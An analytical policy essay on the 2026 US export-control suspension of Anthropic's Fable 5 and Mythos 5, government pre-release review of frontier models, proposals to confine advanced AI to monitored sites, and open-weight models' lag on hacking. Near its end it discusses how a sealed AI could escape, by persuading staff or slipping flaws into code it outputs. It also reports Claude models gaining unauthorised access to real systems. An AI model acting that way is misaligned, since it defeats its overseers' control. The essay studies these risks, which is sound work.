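On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order inviting developers to cooperate with the government before they release powerful models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. Agencies had 60 days to design this framework.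 The order states that nothing in its section on the framework authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

The Commerce Department acted before the framework existed. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and officials then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, could use either model. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, and the letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened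 Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 without a licence. The letter also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained offline.

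On 30 June the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security weaknesses and fix them, contribute to standards for later models and tell the government about malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In its own, more detailed account, Anthropic says it promised government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. None of these commitments concerns nationality, so the government probably wanted leverage over Anthropic's safeguards more than a permanent ban on foreign nationals.

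### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export controls usually work through published rules that list the items needing a licence. An "is informed" letter is faster. In it, BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, confidentially tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, and the requirement applies at once. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June letter the first known use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

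The letter could apply to people inside the United States because of the rule on deemed exports. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, if an engineer in Texas shows controlled blueprints to a colleague from India, the company may need the same licence it would need to send them to India. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

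Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for concern about those services. But the regulation concerns a short list of countries, while the letter also covered people from other countries, such as a nurse in Portugal. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

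It is also doubtful that a user who sends a prompt and reads the answer has received an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a 2016 BIS rule distinguished potential access to a technology from its release. Fable's users never see its weights or code. The House had also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked power over remote access.

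The government could reply that users can partly copy a model through distillation. The Harvard essay compares this with reverse-engineering object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. People can do that with enough effort, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He suggests that a particular answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed for, say, a cyberattack tool. This theory seems better than treating all access as an export, but it would more easily support a ban on certain answers than a ban on helping a foreigner with a tax return.

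Weights fit the law much better, because they are clearly technology. However, Fable's weights never left the servers that ran it, so a control on them would have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that those employees might include people the company needed to fix the safeguards.

No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web (2026)). It argued that the order went beyond what export-control and emergency-powers laws allow (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). Legion dropped the case once access returned. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, says every company building on American AI still faces the same threat (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in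 Law360*). The rule BIS issued in November doesn't settle the question either, because it concerns the supply of chips. A developer whose main product is offline will usually prefer a quick deal to a long lawsuit, so the government may be able to use the same legal theory again without a court testing it.

### The dispute over the danger

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the best public account of the government's case, in remarks quoted by Rozenshtein. Sacks said that a credible partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a serious weakness in the model, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. In his view, it "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Reports citing anonymous sources also described a fear that a group linked to China might exploit the weakness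 to reach Mythos's abilities.

Anthropic answered that the weakness was minor. It argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so a standard that allows a recall over one narrow bypass would stop almost all releases. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with a fair and transparent process.

Anthropic's technical argument seems stronger than the government's, though much of the evidence comes from the company. It says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the department shut down a model whose safeguards its own experts later praised. The government's worry on 12 June was still reasonable. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so a worse failure of the safeguards could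 have given the public abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release. Officials with an alarming report and no time to check it might sensibly prefer a short shutdown to waiting.

Barring only foreign nationals was a strange response to that worry. If the weakness was dangerous, an American criminal could exploit it too, yet the letter left Americans free to use both models. The government presumably chose export law because it was available quickly. Anthropic's complete shutdown happened to address the alleged danger better than the order did.

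Some critics suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic, which the Defense Department was already fighting in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

### Customers and allies

The shutdown also took the models away from people who used them for defence. Axios reports it weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, says the order angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. A security researcher quoted by the R Street Institute, which favours limited regulation, said that if the goal was defence, the order "just scored an own goal against us". The harm to defenders is plausible but hard to measure, partly because they could still use older models for much of the same work.

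Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S* reports Legion's claim that every day of the ban disrupted its product and operations. Fable had been on sale for only three days when it disappeared, but some business software switches to the newest model automatically, as Greenberg Traurig notes, so a company can come to depend on a new model quickly. HSF Kramer advises firms to prepare for suddenly losing essential AI tools. For companies outside the United States, this risk is a new reason to keep a second supplier, possibly a Chinese one.

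In a letter to the Commerce Department on 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called the order a significant new application of export controls and raised concerns about American competitiveness.

### OpenAI's staged release

Soon afterward, two White House offices asked a competitor, OpenAI, to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

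OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a preview for a small group of partners whose participation OpenAI had "shared with the government". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the partners, around 20 companies, a stronger claim than OpenAI's. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users, but accepted the limit as the surest way to a broad release soon. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after announcing the preview.

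Whether OpenAI needed permission is disputed. A White House official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July that "No such permission is required or granted". The liberal think tank Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a government request is not voluntary once the government has punished another company for not cooperating. It also argues that this de facto licensing contradicts the executive order of 2 June. Strictly, it may not, because the order's promise not to require licences covers only one section, and another clause preserves the agencies' existing legal powers. But the argument that the request was not voluntary in practice seems right, because OpenAI had just watched its main competitor lose its best model for two weeks, and it complied with a process it said it disliked.

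### The unpublished framework

The administration finalised its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August describes the framework based on accounts from people briefed at White House meetings. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that limited employees' access and kept detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, so the review may reveal little about the risks of using earlier versions inside the company.

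The framework covers only closed models and expressly places no restrictions on open ones after release. This is awkward for safety because nobody can recall open weights. Perhaps officials believed that the most dangerous models would all be closed, or wanted to avoid a fight with supporters of open models. The framework also does not clearly define a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk.

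Some cooperation was already happening. Fortune (2026) reports that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before its release in July. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to join, and that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models could attract attackers. Each agency that reviews a model also counts as another holder in the leak formula.

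The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives its own party early access to a model before an election and denies it to the other party, though nothing suggests that this has happened.

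### Enforcing a boundary by nationality

The June letter required Anthropic to sort its users by citizenship, which it didn't know. A credit card and an email address don't show citizenship. An internet address gives a rough location, but a filter based on location would have admitted foreign nationals in the US and excluded Americans abroad. Anthropic could have asked users to declare their nationality, but that would have stopped only foreign nationals who answered truthfully. Checking passports and residence permits would have worked better, but Anthropic couldn't have done that for hundreds of millions of people in one evening.

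The threat of criminal charges also made an imperfect filter unattractive. Suppose Fable had 100 million foreign users and a hurried check caught 99% of them. A million would still have got through, and each could have been a violation. An operator that can't tell which users are barred has to either shut everyone out or run a service that barred users can still use. Anthropic chose the shutdown, and most companies would probably do the same under that threat.

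The letter of 26 June was much easier to comply with because it made access depend on membership of a listed organisation instead of nationality. Anthropic could restore access to those organisations' accounts without asking about their employees' nationality, because the letter exempted those employees.

A developer can also learn more about its users if it has time. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, and since October some applicants for its cyber programme have had to show a passport. A second order of this kind might therefore not require a complete shutdown, though ordinary users might have to prove their citizenship to use the newest chatbot. Such an order would still be hard to enforce when people use the model through another company's product, such as a coding tool or a sales platform. Anthropic sees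 only that company's account, so it would have to rely on thousands of business customers to check their own users.

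## Proposals to keep the most capable AI in a few monitored sites

Several proposals would allow advanced AI only in named, guarded facilities, or only on chips that someone can monitor, and ban it everywhere else. The most capable models would then have few or no outside users, so developers would have little need to check users' nationalities. No government has adopted such a plan, so there is no record of leaks to examine, only designs and arguments about whether they would work.

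The designs set their main limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs. The number used to train a model roughly indicates how capable it will be. A direct limit on capability would be better, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas a developer can estimate the FLOP in advance.

### A single facility

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban training runs above a set size everywhere else (the suggested limit is 10²⁴ FLOP) and make cloud companies block them. The member states would also track advanced chips and refuse to supply them to countries that did not sign. *Taking control* (2023) pairs the same consortium with a worldwide cap on computation, so that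 the consortium's researchers would not have to race anyone.

The consortium would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and try to build equally capable ones that are provably safe. It would move on to stronger models only if that worked. The site would have no connection to the internet. Scientists would have to pass strict background checks. They would know only their own part of the work and could go to prison for revealing secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore. They also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would probably make faster progress on safety but be harder to secure.

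The proposal gives much less detail about who would control the consortium. Any country could join and share the benefits, but only a selected group of scientists would do the most advanced research. The proposal has no voting rules and deliberately leaves aside whether governments could ever agree to the ban.

### Inspected data centres

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, offer a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to prevent superintelligence, or AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they think it could cause human extinction. Their treaty would stop everyone from building more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, so the monitored sites would hold chips and existing models rather than a new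 generation of AI.

Each country would have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters above this limit might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely.

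Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code, its data and a FLOP estimate, and could use only techniques on an approved list. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing.

The inspectors would also have to check that chips supposedly running old models were not training new ones. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, or rerun some declared jobs to see whether the results match. They could also limit the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. Much of this has precedents in nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras.

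Undeclared chips are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. By their figures, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while 1,000 would take about twelve days. The treaty therefore also relies on interviews with AI researchers and on asylum for whistleblowers.

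It also provides for inspections of suspicious sites, up to 20 a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But each inspection needs the unanimous approval of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own sites. This seems like a serious flaw, because these two countries are the most able to run a secret project. A veto would at least look suspicious, and each country would still have its own intelligence services.

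### Limits built into chips

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes two caps on computation in *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human. One limits the total computation behind any model's output, including training, to 10²⁷ FLOP. The other limits how fast a system runs to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which he converts to roughly 100,000 H100s working at once. The speed limit matters because a model can often do more when it runs on more computing power.

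Aguirre would enforce the caps partly through the chips themselves. Modern phones can already be disabled if stolen, and AI chips could similarly be designed to run only in approved locations or connect only to chips on a list. A chip could also require a licence for each block of computation, so the issuer could switch a model off by withholding the next licence. The chip's seller would issue licences by default, but a chip could instead require signatures from several parties.

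This plan is the most permissive of the three and does not require a particular building. When Aguirre published it in 2025, nobody had trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP. He thinks the caps could prevent a runaway superintelligence but probably not an AI powerful enough to cause severe disruption. To address that risk, he relies on licensing and strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they were not at fault. The strictest rules would apply to systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy.

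| | MAGIC | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may build the most capable AI | The consortium | Nobody | Licensed developers, below the caps |
| Training limit for everyone else | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of older models | 10²⁷ FLOP, with reports required from 10²⁵ |
| Main checks | Cloud companies, chip tracking | Inspectors on site, intelligence services | Chip hardware, reports to regulators |
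| What remains allowed | Narrow AI, smaller general models | Existing models, narrow AI, small training runs | Nearly all AI that existed in 2025 |
| Who decides | Member states, by unspecified rules | The United States and China, each with a veto | National governments under an agreement |

### What guarding a site takes

Banning the most capable AI outside the monitored sites achieves little if someone can take the model weights out of them. The research organisation RAND (2024) defines five security levels for model weights, based on which attackers each level should withstand.

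| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Rough upper limit of their resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
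| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND lists 38 ways to steal an AI model's weights. They include guessing passwords, bribing staff, getting a spy hired and taking the site by military force. Disconnecting the site from the internet helps against many of these, but some attackers can reach isolated networks. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme have suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security.

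MAGIC could isolate its model weights more easily than an AI company could. RAND assumes that a company must keep its model online for customers, whereas a research site without customers could keep the weights on a closed network. But MAGIC would hold the only advanced AI in the world, so foreign governments would surely treat it as a top-priority target, and it would need RAND's security level 5 from the start.

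Nobody seems close to security level 5. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out what that level would require, dates from May 2026. IFP, a think tank, has published a proposal for a national "sprint" to reach it. The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, could only estimate developers' security levels because the developers had not stated them publicly.

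Anthropic has published more about its security than most companies. Its ASL-3 standard roughly matches level 3, except that it does not cover sophisticated insiders. According to thezvi, the policy of February 2026 requires protection against insiders and recommends level 4 to the whole industry, including protection against a company's own chief executive. Recommending level 4 does not mean that Anthropic has reached it, and the company's later decision to postpone a training run to improve security suggests that it saw important gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that concern about AI-assisted hacking also led to changes in the report's appendix on weight security. This concern applies to every level. For example, a site built for level 3 is no longer safe from criminals if a model lets ten of them do what used to take a hundred government hackers.

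### How governments could lose the option

By the time a government wants such a regime, it may be too late to create one. *The Closing Window* (August 2026), by Peter Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, describes 15 ways this could happen. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible.

The most important problem is that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling, by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year according to estimates Barnett cites. At a factor of 3, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep unmonitored under the draft treaty, could then train it in nine days instead of two years. At a factor of 60, the same drop would take about thirteen months. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but eventually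 they would have to monitor ordinary consumers' computers.

The treaty tries to prevent this by restricting research on better training methods. Scher and colleagues admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but argue that the limits on computation would not last without them. They estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. Tracking them would be much less useful once AI systems can do the research themselves.

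Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, which would make it easier to monitor. But Barnett argues that the number of untracked chips matters more than their share. Even if 99% of chips are in monitored sites, the remaining 1% may be enough for a dangerous training run, and smuggled chips are especially hard to trace because they leave few records. Developers are also getting better at training one model across many distant sites, so a large project could be spread over clusters that are each small enough to be legal.

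Someone may train a catastrophically dangerous model before there are rules confining such models to monitored sites. Inspectors would then have to find every cluster able to run it, and such a cluster might need only a few chips. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because training leaves copies on many machines and no government could prove to its rivals that it had destroyed them all.

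The regime Barnett describes lets people keep using existing models on the assumption that none of them is this dangerous. That assumption may not hold much longer, because his definition includes models that could substantially help develop a more harmful one, and Anthropic already expects future models to double the pace of AI progress.

The argument has weaknesses. A range of 3 to 60 is very wide, and the highest estimate comes from Barnett's own institute. He also concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return, which makes the warning hard to test, since someone could issue it in any year. But his immediate recommendations, such as tracking chips and selling small buyers cloud computing instead of chips, would cost little compared with a halt and seem worthwhile even for a government that doubts it will ever want one.

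### Who would hold the power

Any of these plans would give a lot of power to whoever runs it. Under the draft treaty, officials could monitor training runs, track where AI researchers work and possibly disable chips remotely. A government could use the same powers against its critics. Most countries would also have to accept inspections but would have no vote on the council.

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think the alternative is worse. If a private company builds a superintelligence and manages to control it, perhaps one to ten people would hold more power than any government. A ban would prevent that and allow time to build better institutions. They suggest keeping the authorities' powers narrow, sharing control among several countries and making decisions public.

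This reply works well for a treaty under which nobody builds the system, but much less well for MAGIC, which would eventually create very powerful AI and keep it at one site. If a government or a group of insiders seized that site, they would have no rival with comparable technology. Sharing the benefits among members doesn't address this risk, because whoever controlled the site could stop sharing.

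Aguirre concedes that government control over computing would look a lot like nationalisation. He prefers it to a merger between governments and the largest AI companies, which would give the same people both the hardware and the most powerful software. Requiring several independent parties to approve a chip's licence would also help, though a dozen agencies that answer to one president would not count as independent.

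### One target for thieves

Concentrating the weights in one place reduces the number of holders that could leak them. If each holder had a 1% chance of a leak per year, ten laboratories would have about a 10% chance of at least one leak, compared with 1% for a single site. But the single site would attract far more determined attackers, so its risk would probably be higher than 1%. A single site is safer only if its security improves by more than the attackers' efforts do.

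Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as evidence that a large organisation can keep a secret. The US military concealed the project's nature from 1942 to 1946, although some 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. This is a poor example, because the military hid the project from the public but not from the Soviet Union, a rival that had spies inside it. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on details of the bomb's design.

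Guarding the computers also doesn't stop scientists from sharing what they know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation can be enough to convey some of the methods that improve AI. This is a particular problem for MAGIC. If its researchers, for safety reasons, found a way to get the same capability from a smaller model, someone outside who learned the method could use it to make the largest existing models much stronger.

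### Countries that stay out

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. For the plan to work, nearly every country that has the chips and the expertise would therefore have to join.

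The treaty would offer members access to chips, which non-members could not buy. Those that still refused to join would face sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on their data centres. Members would promise not to treat justified strikes as acts of aggression.

These threats might work against a small country, but it is hard to imagine them working against a nuclear power, whose leaders would be unlikely to accept the bombing of a data centre because they had signed a treaty allowing it. Nuclear arms control is a mixed precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept many countries from building a bomb, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built one. Scher and colleagues believe that even one such failure could be fatal with superintelligence, so their treaty would have to work better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty it imitates.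 They can reply that leaders who believed the danger was that great would have a strong reason of their own not to build superintelligence. That is probably the plan's best hope, but most leaders do not currently believe the danger is that great.

### Benefits lost outside

All the designs allow narrow AI, such as systems that read medical images or drive cars. The draft treaty would also let people keep using the general models that already exist when it takes effect. Most of the loss would come from the better models that nobody could build. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP was below what the Chinese company DeepSeek had used for one of its 2024 models. If the treaty had been in force since then, Claude Mythos would almost certainly not exist, and the software flaws its first users found with it would not be known so soon. But defenders would have had less need to find them quickly, because attackers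 would not have had such models either.

People will judge this loss differently depending on how dangerous they think advanced AI is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify giving up the benefits, but someone who puts the chance at one in a million would reasonably want the medicines. MAGIC is meant to avoid this choice by doing the research itself and sharing the results with all its members, though one careful institution would probably discover less than many competing ones.

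### What leaves a sealed site

A sealed AI still affects the world if people act on what it produces. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the consortium's first results to be scientific, such as new medical treatments, and want staff to verify that each is safe before releasing it. Staff can do this well for some results, such as a new drug, which they can test on cells and animals before any patient takes it. But a long computer program may contain a deliberate flaw that no reviewer notices, and nobody can fully test advice on economic policy until a government follows it. Staff also can't make ideas safe the way a top-level biosafety laboratory sterilises everything that leaves it, because an idea has to stay intact to be useful.

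The site could release only results that outsiders can check, such as mathematical proofs and protein designs. This would make the site considerably safer, but it would rule out much of what a general-purpose AI is useful for. The staff would still have to read the system's answers, and a system more persuasive than any human might talk one of them into helping it.

Confinement may also fail through an ordinary mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured.

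## How long boundaries last under commercial pressure and the spread of capability

A boundary can fail within months, even without a leak. Someone outside may build an equally capable model, or the developer may decide that keeping the boundary costs too much revenue.

### The lag behind closed models

The lag is the time between a capability first appearing in a closed frontier model and appearing in an open-weight one. Once people can download a model with that capability, a boundary around the closed model no longer keeps the capability from the public, so the lag is roughly the longest that such a boundary can help against misuse.

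AISI published its first estimate for hacking in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest tasks needed only a technical background, and the hardest needed about ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models of February at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

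AISI also tested the models on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. A model with the necessary hacking skills may also stall on a long attack because it loses track of the plan.

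The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

Epoch AI has measured the lag in several other ways. In May 2026, it reported that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, according to an index that combines many tests. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, used a similar index for hacking alone. In August 2025, Epoch AI had also estimated that people at home could use a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 to run models as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

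| Published | Source | What was measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, on one gaming chip | 6–12 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4–5 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Long simulated attack (GLM-5.2) | Just under 7 months |
| October 2026 | Lee and Barry | Hacking index (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months |

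### Why the estimates differ

The figures differ mainly because they measure different skills. A general index averages skills where open-weight models are close behind with skills where they are further behind. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an overview of its research, gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. Closed models also seem to have a larger lead in hacking than in general ability, especially in long attacks.

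The gaming-chip estimate covers only models small enough to run on one chip, but Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, has nearly 3 trillion parameters and needs a large server. A capability may therefore reach well-equipped attackers some months before it reaches someone with a home computer. Its spread to home computers matters for proposals to monitor large clusters of chips, because nobody plans to inspect gaming computers.

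Any estimate of the lag behind the frontier based on a single model is also quite uncertain. Epoch AI's index gave the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But the uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159, so it could be anywhere from level with the frontier to about eight months behind. An average over several models is more reliable.

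The real lag may be longer than these estimates for two reasons. Developers can tune their models to public tests, even by accident, and Epoch AI warns that this is more likely with small open models. The estimates also count from the closed model's release, though its developer usually has it for some time before then. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

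All these estimates also measure past lags, by comparing today's open-weight models with older closed ones. A developer considering a boundary needs to know how long others will take to match its newest model, and that lag will equal the past one only if the pace of catching up stays the same.

### What the lag meant for Claude Mythos Preview

The first model to rival Mythos Preview was a closed model, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026, sixteen days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. AISI counts both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. GPT-5.5 gave customers outside Glasswing a partial substitute, as the version of Mythos that Anthropic announced in April was much better at developing exploits. The models' similar scores understate this gap because the comparison used an earlier version of Mythos and tests on which both models were near the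 maximum, as Ho (2026) points out in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*.

For open-weight models, adding 4 to 7 months to 7 April gives a date between early August and early November. AISI warned against this kind of projection because its results did not show whether open-weight models could match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

In July, Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

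The evidence from August is mixed. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored higher than Fable 5 at finding known flaws but lower at exploiting them. Nathan Lambert, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), considers GLM-5.3 the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos Preview. Lee and Barry's estimate of a 6 to 7 month lag suggests otherwise. If they count back from the model's release, GLM-5.3 is at the level of the frontier in January or February, before Mythos Preview.

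The clearest evidence concerns Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither completed the hardest one. According to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026), AISI had switched off Mythos 5's safeguards, so the comparison was with abilities available only to vetted users. K3.1 Pro needed no such change because it refused nothing, and a successful attack cost about $42.

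Mythos 5 came out in June, so its lag on this test was about five months. Mythos Preview was two months older and presumably no more capable, which puts its lag at seven months at most. The projection was about right, although one set of simulated networks is limited evidence.

By November, Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5.2. Restricted access can therefore give defenders a lead of perhaps five to seven months that renews with each new model, as long as closed developers stay ahead. Anthropic's pause in general releases, announced at the end of November, could shrink this lead if competitors do not pause too.

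### How a capability spreads

Capability spreads fastest when developers build it independently. OpenAI must have trained most of GPT-5.5 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so stricter security at Anthropic would not have delayed it. Leading developers use similar chips and methods and often reach similar results at about the same time.

Distillation, or training a new model on a closed model's answers, requires access to the closed model, so a model that only vetted organisations can use is harder to distil. Distillation also captures only what appears in the model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than the American models. This is a plausible hypothesis, because closed models often refuse hacking requests, and refusals would teach a new model little about hacking.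 If it is true, classifiers slow the spread of a capability as well as its misuse.

But that effect would not last long. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports Moonshot's own test of how well its models exploit real software flaws. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, and K3.1 Pro, released three months later after much more training, solved 81%.

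Someone who stole the weights would have no lag. The public might not benefit, because a government that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret. Theft is therefore most worrying for boundaries meant to hold against other states.

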